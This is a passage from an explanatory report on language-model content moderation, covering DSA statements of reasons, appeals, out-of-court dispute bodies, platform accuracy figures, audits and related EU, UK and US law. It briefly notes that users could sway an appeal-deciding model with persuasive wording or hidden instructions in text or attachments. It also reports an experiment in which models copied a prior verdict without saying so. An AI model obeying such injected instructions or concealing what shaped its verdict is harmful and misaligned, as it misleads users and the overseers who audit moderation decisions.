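Every statement also needs a main category. Ranucci and colleagues count seventeen, of which fourteen name a type of harmful or illegal content and three are for everything else. The Commission's technical page lists sixteen, leaving out "Not captured by any high-level category". Further categories and keywords are optional.

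The official keywords show that the categories overlap. Ranucci and colleagues report that the keywords for "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" include nudity, age-specific restrictions and goods or services not permitted on the platform. A platform that removes a post that does offer drugs for sale could choose this category or "Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products". Either would be correct, because anything that breaks a platform's rule on drugs also violates its terms. The schema has no rule for choosing between them. Everything in "Cyber violence against women" also falls under "Cyber violence".

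Two platforms that remove the same posts can therefore publish quite different statistics. A single platform's figures can also jump if it changes how it fills in the field, for instance by giving the task to a language model, even if its moderation stays the same.

Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 assign categories to passages from the terms of 31 large services. It used the catch-all more than any other category. Since a model has no legal risk to avoid, they take this as a sign that the schema itself encourages vague reporting. But in a test on 75 passages, their annotator agreed with only 30% of the categories the model assigned, and with 12% for the catch-all. The annotator was one of the researchers and had no legal training, so either the annotator or the model could have been wrong. The overlapping keywords, which anyone can check, support the argument better, and Ranucci and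 colleagues also give them the most weight.

They propose adding a required attribute for the kind of rule the platform enforced, such as a rule against harm, a commercial rule or a condition for holding an account. Many platform rules cover matters, such as seller verification, that fit only the catch-all categories in the current list.

### What the entries leave out

Brandes compared the database's schema with his ten questions for a decision record. He graded what the attributes can express, whatever platforms actually enter.

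| Coverage | Questions |
|---|---|
| In full | On what material the decision rested; who or what decided; under which rule; what status resulted |
| In part | What someone claimed, and who; what the status does not establish |
| Not at all | Why the matter was not already settled; what must stay true; whether anyone can repeat the decision; how to challenge it |

"In full" is a generous grade for the question of who or what decided. The platform's name and the automation field are sufficient for that grade, so an entry can receive it without revealing that a language model made the decision. Brandes raised the grade from "in part" after noticing that he had held the schema to a stricter standard than his own format.

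Brandes examined 25 entries, including the one with "empty" in the field for the facts. Each came from a different platform, chosen at random from the 396 in the database, and nearly all date from November 2, 2026. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, although the schema has an attribute for this. Fifteen of the 18 repeated the ground or category, described the procedure or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but not what in the item had broken it.

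The count depends on what qualifies as a reason. Under Brandes's original coding rule, phrases such as "Photo Quality Issue" or "because it contains pre-owned products" qualified. Under a stricter rule that requires a fact about the particular item, 24 of the 25 statements gave no reason. The exception concerned a browser extension that the platform had removed for requesting two permissions it didn't use. The statement named both permissions, so the developer would know what to fix.

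Free text rarely filled the gaps in the schema. One statement described a user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which at least signals doubt. Another included instructions for a host to regain access to short-term rentals by updating some registration details. One entry's keyword indicated that the content was not in German, but its language field recorded German.

A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent human coder graded them. The sample is also small. If the 25 platforms are treated as a random sample, 18 out of 25 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about half to almost nine in ten. The result doesn't estimate the share of all statements, because Google Shopping and a small news site count equally. However, it is consistent with a 2026 study by Groesch and colleagues, cited by Ranucci and colleagues, in which nearly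 half of the platforms examined provided no meaningful information beyond the required category.

These findings are about the public entries, and the notices that users receive may be better. The clearest difference is the route of appeal, which Article 17 requires in the notice but the Commission left out of the database because it matters only to the person concerned. None of Brandes's 25 statements mentioned one, but for this reason that isn't evidence that the platforms failed to tell their users. The notice can also quote the post, while the public entry can't if the quotation would reveal personal data.

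The missing reasons are harder to excuse, because the Commission expects platforms to submit the facts and grounds they gave the user. If a platform fills both texts from the same template, a vague entry probably means a vague notice. Platforms assign each entry a unique identifier. If they included it in the notice, the woman could look up the entry for her post and check whether it gives the same reason and whether it describes the decision as automated.

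## Appeals and human review

When the woman who wrote about the man on the bus taps "Appeal", she files an internal complaint under the DSA. The platform must review its decision and, if her complaint gives sufficient grounds, reverse it without undue delay. Article 20, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also entitles her to a reasoned answer and to information about other ways to challenge the removal. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not leave them to automated tools alone.

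A reviewer who reads the post and makes up her own mind clearly satisfies this rule. It is less clear whether a supervisor who oversees thousands of a model's verdicts and opens a handful satisfies it, because the rule doesn't explicitly require a person to read every post.

### What the user can send

A careful reviewer could restore the woman's post without hearing from her, because the post shows that she was quoting an insult. The youth worker who warned about the blue tablets has a harder case, because the fact that would help most, their job, isn't in the post. They need a way to tell the reviewer what they do and preferably to prove it.

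In 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that neither Facebook nor Instagram appeared to let people explain their appeals or support them with evidence.

Meta has since promised to change this, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. Users who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will get a text box and can attach up to three files. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) adds that Meta has four months from the end of November to introduce this. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, considers the improvements superficial and lists unjustified account suspensions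 among the remaining problems.

The new form should help the youth worker, who could attach a letter from an employer. But a dealer could forge such a letter, so the form's usefulness depends on how much time reviewers have to check what people submit.

### What the reviewer writes back

The reviewer usually sees the post, the original decision and the user's reasons, then restores the post or confirms the removal. Some cases call for a partial reversal, such as restoring a nude photograph for adults only. Of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues examined, only Pinterest reported partial reversals, which made up 0.5% of its appeal decisions.

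When a post is restored on appeal, the record should include the reason. The model may have misread the post, lacked context or applied an outdated rule, or the platform may have changed its policy since the removal. A misreading is a reason to test the model on similar posts, and missing context is a reason to change what goes into the prompt. If the rule was outdated, as in the woman's case, the platform should look for every other removal made under it.

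The reason also matters if the platform trains models on appeal decisions, as Meta has reportedly done. Version 7 of the policy lets people quote a slur to report abuse, so "keep" is the right label for the woman's post, but it would be wrong under version 6. If the training data doesn't include the policy version, the model would learn from two contradictory examples.

### How often platforms reverse themselves

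According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated a higher rate of 39% from official reports for the second half of 2025, when very large platforms reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints.

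The difference doesn't necessarily mean that platforms have become more willing to admit mistakes. Maynard left out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search because Google did not report their outcomes. Counting them all as unsuccessful would lower the rate to 28%.

The rates for individual services differ much more.

| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Fully or partly reversed |
|---|---|---|
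| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The shops' figures may differ from the other platforms' because disputes over product listings are unlike disputes over jokes, but that doesn't explain the gap between TikTok and YouTube. None of these figures is an error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Agarwal and colleagues add that totals pooled across platforms can't show whether any one platform met its own target.

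Users do not appeal most moderation decisions. TikTok sent about 169 million statements of reasons to the EU database in the same half-year. Even if every complaint concerned one of those decisions, users contested only about 9% of them.

Some people, though, appeal too often. YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in those six months, about one for every five complaints it received. During such a suspension under the DSA, the platform stops processing the person's complaints. Many hopeless appeals would lower YouTube's reversal rate, but so would reviewers who reject too many valid ones, and YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded.

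### Taking the dispute outside

A user in the EU can also take the case to an out-of-court dispute body, which a national regulator certifies under Article 21 of the DSA. Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine such bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Nearly all are free for users, and the platforms cover the costs. Their decisions don't bind the platform, which only has to engage with them in good faith.

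Few people pursue out-of-court disputes over moderation decisions. According to Maynard, very large platforms reported 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the centre handles disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. The user fills in a short form in one of seven languages. Staff check whether the centre handles that kind of dispute and then ask the platform for the content. If the platform provides it, they decide whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. If the platform hasn't provided it after 30 days, the centre may issue a *default decision* in the user's favour without judging the post. If the user is complaining about a post that is still online, staff can open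 the link instead of relying on the platform to send the content.

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Decisions took 65 days on average.

| Subject of the dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after viewing the content | Platform overturned in these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
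| Removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it saw the content. Most of those cases concerned posts that someone else wanted removed, so the more relevant figure for a user whose own post was removed is 52%. The youth worker might have a better chance than that, because the centre overturned 65 of the 100 removals it reviewed under rules on restricted goods and services, which usually cover drugs. It also reviewed 19 posts that platforms had left up under these rules and agreed with the platform every time, so every mistake it found in this small, self-selected group of cases was a removal.

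Default decisions inflate other statistics on how often platforms lose. Maynard reports that 85.5% of the out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platform. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the original decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded proceedings. But 72% of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions were default decisions, and counting them as defeats for the platform would raise its share of decisions against platforms from 59% to 88%. At User Rights, missing information determined 66% of the decisions on restricted content where platforms were supposed to supply the material. Figures around 85% therefore probably reflect platforms' failure to hand over evidence as much as their misjudgment of posts.

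When User Rights carried out a substantive legal review, the platform's assessment failed 72.1% of the time. This is still high, though people who bother to appeal a second time probably have stronger cases than average. The dispute bodies also have an interest in the system's success. Two of the article's authors work for User Rights and the other three for Tremau, which sells moderation software.

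Winning an appeal doesn't always change the outcome for the user. Counting early settlements, 69% of the people who complained to User Rights about TikTok got what they wanted, compared with less than 7% of those who complained about Meta's platforms.

### Who brings the disputes

Only 16% of eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe came from people who, like the woman and the youth worker, wanted their own content back. In 44% the user wanted an account restored, and in 39% the complainant wanted the platform to take something down.

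Organisations file many of the cases in the last group. Three civil society groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, accounted for more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. After a Champions League match in March 2026, another non-profit, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram. The centre had reviewed 20 of these when it wrote its report, and it disagreed with Meta on all 20.

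Such groups choose posts that they believe break the rules, so their success rate can't be generalized to all the posts that platforms leave up. But they do find mistakes that someone appealing a removal would never report. The platforms have implemented only a handful of the decisions the centre sent them in the three groups' cases.

### Suspended accounts

A user whose post is removed can write another, but losing an account can mean losing contacts, photographs and sometimes an income. There may also be no single post to dispute in an appeal. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about accounts in June 2025, and they soon became its most common type, with more than 14,000 requests by March 2026.

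The reason platforms most often gave these users was a breach of "account policies", followed by breaches of the rules on nudity and on fraud. The first reason is nearly useless for an appeal because it doesn't identify the post, message or login that caused the suspension.

TikTok suspended the account of a user in Romania for hate speech. The user complained to the centre in March 2025, and in May TikTok supplied the post that had led to the suspension. The centre's reviewers read the post and found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. The centre recommended restoring the post and deleting the strike against the account, and TikTok did both.

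Meta gave the centre the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2%. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they couldn't find the content, although the user had provided the information the platforms had agreed to search with. At other times they sent only the profile's short biography. Eder and colleagues explain that some platforms struggle to trace a decision through their own systems and reconstruct an account's history. If this is the cause, better decision records would fix the problem. But the centre describes platforms as "unable or unwilling" to supply the content, and its data don't show which.

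When the centre cannot review a suspension, the user wins by default, but nobody has examined whether the suspension was justified. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed, but these were too few and too unusual for that rate to be applied to the thousands it couldn't review.

The centre does not accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, so it can't review some of the most serious accusations. If a platform closed a parent's account over a medical photograph of their child, the parent would have to rely on the platform's own appeal, another dispute body or a court.

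Larger waves of suspensions are even harder to assess. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month, but more people may have heard of the group and reported their cases. A recorded takedown also isn't necessarily a mistake or the work of a language model. The numbers are a good reason to examine the cases, but doing so would require content that Meta rarely supplies.

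### Reviewers who see the model's verdict

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. In appeals, it can make a platform's statistics look better. Suppose 100 people appeal against wrongful removals, and a reviewer working unaided would restore 80 of the posts. If the reviewer accepts the model's verdict without thinking in half the cases, they restore only 40. The overturn rate halves even though the model makes as many mistakes as before. A low rate like YouTube's could therefore reflect good first decisions, many hopeless complaints, reviewers who seldom contradict the software, or a mix of these.

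The closest experiments involved ordinary participants rather than professional moderators. Readers mislabeled more harmless tweets when they saw GPT-3's arguments that the tweets were hateful than when they saw no arguments. In the test by Sekwenz and colleagues, arguments on both sides misled participants less than a single wrong suggestion did.

Moderators know the rules better and have more practice, which should make them harder to mislead. But they also learn how often the model is right. If it is right nine times out of ten, agreeing with it is fast and seldom gets a reviewer into trouble, and the case it gets wrong looks much like the others. Meta compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using the model. This measures how well the model and the reviewers do separately, but not what the reviewers do once they know the model's answer.

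Hiding the verdict from a reviewer is harder in an appeal, because the appeal reveals that the platform removed the post. A platform could get around this by mixing appealed posts into the ordinary review queue. The reviewer would first judge the post without knowing it had been appealed, then read the user's explanation and the model's reasons, and then confirm or change the decision. If the platform records both decisions, it can see how often reading the model's reasons changed a reviewer's mind, and in which direction.

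The reviewer does need to see the full record eventually. Otherwise, nobody would notice the outdated prompt in the woman's case.

A platform can measure automation bias directly by inserting posts it knows to be harmless, drawn from a golden set, into the human review queue. Half the reviewers would see a false "remove" verdict and half would see no verdict. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct answers from 50% to 40%, the platform would need about 390 judgements in each group, which is very little work for a company that decides millions of complaints.

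### Time, staff and languages

The time a reviewer has for each appeal matters as much as the information on their screen. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). In the second half of 2025, it had 3,674 moderators and decided 15.4 million complaints, or about 4,200 per moderator. If they had worked eight hours a day on nothing else, they would have had around 13 minutes per complaint.

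Reviewers also have other work. If appeals took up a quarter of their time, they would have just over three minutes for each one, including the time to watch the video, read the complaint and look up the rule. This is only an estimate, and some complaints are easy, but it suggests that most appeals can't get the kind of examination that a dispute body spends weeks on.

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. When a post is removed this way, an appeal is the first point at which a person might look at it.

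The person reviewing an appeal also has to understand the language it concerns. Platforms report how many moderators work in each language, but Trujillo and colleagues found these figures hard to use. A moderator who speaks three languages may be counted three times. Meta reported all its moderators as proficient in English, and those who work in languages such as Spanish and Portuguese also handle content from outside the EU. YouTube listed 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do. Readers can't tell from these figures whether a complaint in Slovak reaches someone who reads Slovak.

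There are signs that platforms' handling of reports and appeals sometimes falls short. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the cases it reviewed from digiQ, a Slovak association that mostly reported hate speech in Slovak. Many of these posts had escaped automated filters, and others may never have been assessed. Outside Europe, APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* describes slow or inadequate responses to appeals, particularly in markets with little influence over the company. According to APC, this problem existed before May 2026, when Meta announced 8,000 layoffs that included staff on its integrity teams.

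### What Meta's employees told the Guardian

On November 25, 2026, the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who said that the move to AI had made it harder for users to get bad decisions corrected. According to Dupré, the employees described "skeleton teams," and one had tried several times to contact certain teams about a problem before learning that they no longer existed. Another said that even people who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help, especially with a nuanced case.

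The two summaries of the article differ on the size of the cuts. Dupré writes that some teams have two thirds or half of their former staff, while bdnews24.com writes that layoffs reduced some groups by half or two thirds. A team of 30 would have 20 or 15 people left by Dupré's account and 15 or 10 by bdnews24.com's.

Meta rejected the criticism. It cited its figure of 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and said that users can appeal decisions they think are wrong. It called claims of politically motivated enforcement baseless.

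Meta's figures cover the first verdict, whereas much of the employees' complaint is about what happens after a wrong one. Suppose the old system wrongly removed 1,000 posts, 100 users appealed, and reviewers restored 80 of the posts. The new system wrongly removes 870 posts, 87 users appeal, and the depleted review teams restore only about 43. The number of posts that stay down by mistake falls from 920 to about 827, so Meta could truthfully report an improvement. But unsuccessful appeals against wrongful removals more than double, from 20 to about 44.

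These numbers are invented, but Meta could publish the real ones. It would need to report how long appeals take, how many receive human review and how often a panel of specialists agrees with the outcome, before and after the cuts.

### Appeals decided by a model

A model can answer an appeal within seconds, at any hour and in many languages. That speed matters to the youth worker, because a warning about a dangerous batch of pills is of little use 65 days later. A model can also generate follow-up questions, such as who the youth worker's warning was for or whether the woman was quoting someone. An appeal form gives users only one attempt to guess what the reviewer needs to know.

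An appeal should be able to catch mistakes in the first decision. But if the same model reviews the woman's appeal with the same prompt, it will read version 6 of the policy again and find no exception for people who report abuse, no matter how many times it is run.

In borderline cases, chance can decide an appeal. If a model answers "remove" in 60% of runs, a new run would restore the post 40% of the time. A user who could appeal three times would have a 78% chance of winning at least once, whether or not the post breaks a rule. Showing the model its first verdict might make its answers more consistent, but perhaps only because the model copies that verdict and leaves this out of its answer, as models often did in Young's experiment.

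Review by a different model that sees the current policy but not the first verdict would be more independent. If two models each wrongly uphold one removal in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly uphold the same removal in only one case in a hundred. In practice their errors are probably related, since even the latest commercial models tend to confuse counterspeech with the speech it opposes. Disagreement between two models is a good reason to involve a person, but agreement is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than the one-in-a-hundred figure suggests.

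An appeal lets the user write directly to the person or model deciding it. Wording that persuades a model will probably work repeatedly, and users will share it. The same is true of instructions hidden in the text or in an attached file. People can lie to human reviewers too, but wording that persuades one reviewer may fail with the next.

A model could restore posts when the mistake is clear and pass every other appeal to a person, so that no user would lose an appeal without human review. Scammers would still try to manipulate the model into restoring their posts, so staff would have to check a sample of the restored posts. The law may also require this supervision, because Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers all decisions on complaints, including those in the user's favour.

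In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed its decision in 46% of complaints. If a model had correctly handled all of those, human moderators would have had nearly twice as long to review each of the rest.

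## Legal duties and outside audits

A successful appeal restores the woman's post, but it doesn't help other people who lost posts to the same outdated prompt and never appealed. To catch mistakes on that scale, the DSA relies on duties that platforms owe to regulators, researchers and the public. The strictest duties apply only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

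### Error rates in the transparency reports

Very large platforms must publish a report on their moderation every six months, including how accurate their automated tools are in each official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the format for these reports. Platforms have to give accuracy, precision and recall, describe how they calculated them and justify their choice of indicators. They also decide who determines the right answers against which the tools are measured.

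The first reports in this format came out in early 2026 and cover July to December 2025. The table shows the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected from them. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the items tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
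| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

If a platform calculated all three figures on the same items, they reveal how many of those items broke a rule:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

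The fraction divides the share of items with a wrong verdict by the number of wrong verdicts per violation, counting both missed violations and wrongful removals.

The results suggest that the platforms ran very different tests. Facebook's figures fit a test on ordinary posts, nearly all of them harmless. That would explain how it can report 100% accuracy even though its software misses almost half of the violations. TikTok's figures fit a test on a collection in which 96% of the items broke a rule. Readers can infer little about undiscovered violations from a recall of 93.8% on such a collection. The regulation may have encouraged this kind of test, because it requires platforms to report recall "for automatically removed content", although recall depends on the violations that stayed up.

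Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all come from the same set of posts. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged results from different systems or countries.

YouTube's recall is the strangest figure. Taken literally, YouTube's figures imply that a million items would include about 10,800 violations, and that the software would remove 19 items, 16 of them correctly. Software that removed nothing would also be 98.9% accurate. Yet YouTube reported taking nearly 30 million actions on its own initiative in those six months, so its recall figure probably covers only a narrow class of automated removals. For ads, it reported a recall of 99.96%.

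### What counts as an error

TikTok's precision matches a figure in Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, which reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions as accurate. If every unconfirmed decision counts as an error, the error rate is 2.4%. TikTok reported 112 million removals in half a year, 93.8% of them automated, so that rate means about 2.5 million wrong removals.

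Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, defines errors differently. It gives an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, meaning that Meta later restored 4.1% of the content its software had acted on. The rate excludes wrongful removals that nobody corrected, and Meta calls it only "directionally" informative.

In the newer reports, 1 minus precision gives an error rate of 4% for Facebook and 3% for Instagram. Meta's worldwide figures for mid-2026, which come from people labelling samples of removed content, are about 9% and 8%. The two sets are compatible because the EU figures cover only automated removals and an earlier period. But a reader who saw only one set could easily misjudge Meta's error rate by a factor of two.

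The figures also vary by subject, which the averages don't show. Spam made up 46% of the posts that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. Posts about restricted goods and services, the likely category for the youth worker's warning, made up 7%. Software removed 71% of these, and Meta restored posts in 39% of the complaints about their removal.

The breakdown by language was supposed to show another kind of difference, but some platforms didn't provide one. Facebook and Instagram reported on all 24 official EU languages, and X on seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts. Country figures are a poor substitute in places such as Belgium, where people post in several languages.

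Figures from different periods may not be comparable if a platform changes what it counts. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2025. The figure for the next half-year was 112 million, but it included comments for the first time. The regulation requires platforms to explain such changes, but people who quote the total can easily leave the explanation out.

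Platforms must also report how much forbidden content people see. Meta reports that the share of Facebook views worldwide that went to nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026, and it credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. The drop is some evidence that the models find more violations, but the figures don't measure how many harmless pictures they removed.

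### Risk assessments and yearly audits

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms to assess once a year how their services could cause serious harm across society, including harm to freedom of expression. They must consider how their moderation systems affect these risks and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. They must also do an assessment before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. This requirement seems to cover replacing most human review with a language model, although the law doesn't mention that case.

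The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, publishes a yearly report with the Commission on the most prominent and recurrent risks. The second came out on July 1, 2026.

Under Article 37, each very large platform must also pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it meets its DSA duties, including those on notices about illegal content, complaints and transparency reports. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, then publish the audit report and its own response. The published version may leave out confidential information, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists the audit reports and responses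 for Facebook and Instagram, along with the risk assessments.

Platforms choose their own auditors. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) defines an auditing organisation as one that the audited company "has contracted". To limit the conflict of interest, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act bars auditors from selling the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, auditing it for more than ten consecutive years, or accepting fees that depend on the result. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason not to be too severe.

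KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026) concludes that audit outcomes are steadily improving but content moderation and transparency reporting "remain challenging". These audits largely predate the switch to language models, so they can't show whether the switch has made moderation better or worse.

An auditor can also give a positive opinion without judging whether a platform's decisions on complaints were right. The auditor can find that the complaints system works and that qualified staff answer on time, and leave the decisions themselves unexamined. The woman's platform could pass such an audit with the wrong policy in its prompt.

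### Researchers' access to data

Researchers could provide a second check. Article 40 entitles them to publicly accessible data from very large platforms. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study the risks covered by Article 34. Studying wrongful removals generally requires this vetted access, because removed posts are no longer public.

Access has been slow in practice. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had "burdensome procedures and tools" for researchers requesting public data, techyes reports. If researchers struggle to get public posts, they can hardly count on getting removed posts and the prompts that led to their removal.

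### The Commission's cases against Meta, TikTok and X

The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its global annual turnover. Its main case about notices and appeals is against Meta. The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025) describes the preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram gave users no easy way to flag illegal content, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist material. The Commission also objected to how Meta handled appeals.

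In late November 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's commitments, which include the new appeal form with space for reasons and evidence. Under Article 71 of the DSA, such commitments are binding and end the part of a case they cover without a finding that the company broke the law. The Commission can reopen it if the company breaks its commitments. Meta must therefore improve its appeals, but there is no ruling to guide other platforms.

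Other findings against Meta and TikTok concern the protection of minors and have little to do with wrongful removals. The Next Web's *Meta found in breach of EU law* (2026) reports preliminary findings from April 2026 that Meta failed to keep children under 13 off its platforms. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) raised similar concerns about the safety of minors' accounts on TikTok.

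In December 2025, the Commission issued the first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million for its misleading blue checkmarks, its poor archive of advertisements and the obstacles it created for researchers. The Commission's inquiry into how X handles notices about illegal content, opened two years earlier, was still running.

### The EU's AI Act and data protection law

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has logging and explanation rules that would suit content moderation well, but they apply to high-risk systems, and moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to keep those logs for at least six months, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. For systems that aren't part of regulated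 products, "high-risk" mainly means the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing.

The list does include systems that evaluate workers' performance, so the logging duty could cover software that grades a platform's human reviewers but not a language model that replaces them.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. Neither date affects moderation unless it is added to Annex III. The AI Act's separate rules for companies that build general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Meta publishes reports under them, but the provision it cites covers training data, not decisions on posts.

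Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has agreed to it, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Removing one post will often not have a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply, but suspending an account that someone needs for their work is much more likely to.

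The Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 of the GDPR to X in July 2024. Danny Mekić had discovered that X had made his account harder to find. The court held that this was an automated decision with significant effects, because he used the account professionally, and that X owed him information about it.

A platform can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a reviewer click "confirm". In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a model's verdict might count as the decision if reviewers nearly always adopt it. The Court hasn't established this for moderation, but automation bias could become a legal problem as well as a practical one.

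When Article 22 of the GDPR applies, Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice said that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that providing a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead explain how different data would have changed the result.

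That suggestion suits language models better than asking them to explain their verdicts. A platform could run the youth worker's post again without the price, or with a bio that mentions youth work, and report whether the verdict changed.

### The United Kingdom

Section 23 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to keep written records of their risk assessments and of the measures they take to comply with the Act. A service that departs from the official codes of practice must record what it does instead. The section does not require services to record why they removed a particular post.

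Other sections help users more directly. Section 21 requires a complaints procedure that also covers complaints about software restricting someone's content in a way the terms of service did not provide for. That could include the woman's case if the platform's published policy allowed her post but its prompt to the model did not. Section 71 goes further and forbids the largest services from taking down content or suspending users except as their terms allow, though it depends on the regulator, Ofcom, deciding which services are in that group.

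Ofcom can demand information from a company and, under section 104, order a report from an outside expert at the company's expense. This lets it investigate a specific suspicion in depth, but there is no yearly audit, so nobody examines a company unless Ofcom decides to act.

### The United States

US law protects the platform's choice of what to carry. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could moderate and required them to explain individual removals. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because those courts hadn't considered the laws' full scope. But the majority wrote that a platform which selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed is engaging in expression that the First Amendment protects. It told the lower courts to ask whether the required explanations would unduly burden that expression.

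Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a person with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model decides what is hateful. The Court did not answer the question. A platform that writes a detailed policy prompt and checks the results would have a better claim that the verdicts are its own expression than one that leaves the definition to the model.

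Even where the Constitution would allow a claim, Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 usually blocks it. The statute bars treating an online service as the publisher of someone else's content. It also protects services that restrict, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. In *Sikhs for Justice v. Facebook* (2015), a federal court in California used the first rule to dismiss a discrimination claim over a page that Facebook had blocked in India.

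States have had mixed success in requiring transparency instead. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. But Meta publishes a transparency report under Texas law. In most cases, an American user in the woman's position gets whatever explanation and appeal the platform chooses to offer.

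### The Oversight Board's inquiry

Private oversight could matter more where the law demands little. The Oversight Board's industry-wide inquiry, opened on October 1, 2026, invited public comments on six subjects:

- how these systems compare with classifiers and human reviewers;
- how to route posts and pass difficult ones to people;
- how to let models use context without introducing bias or invented output;
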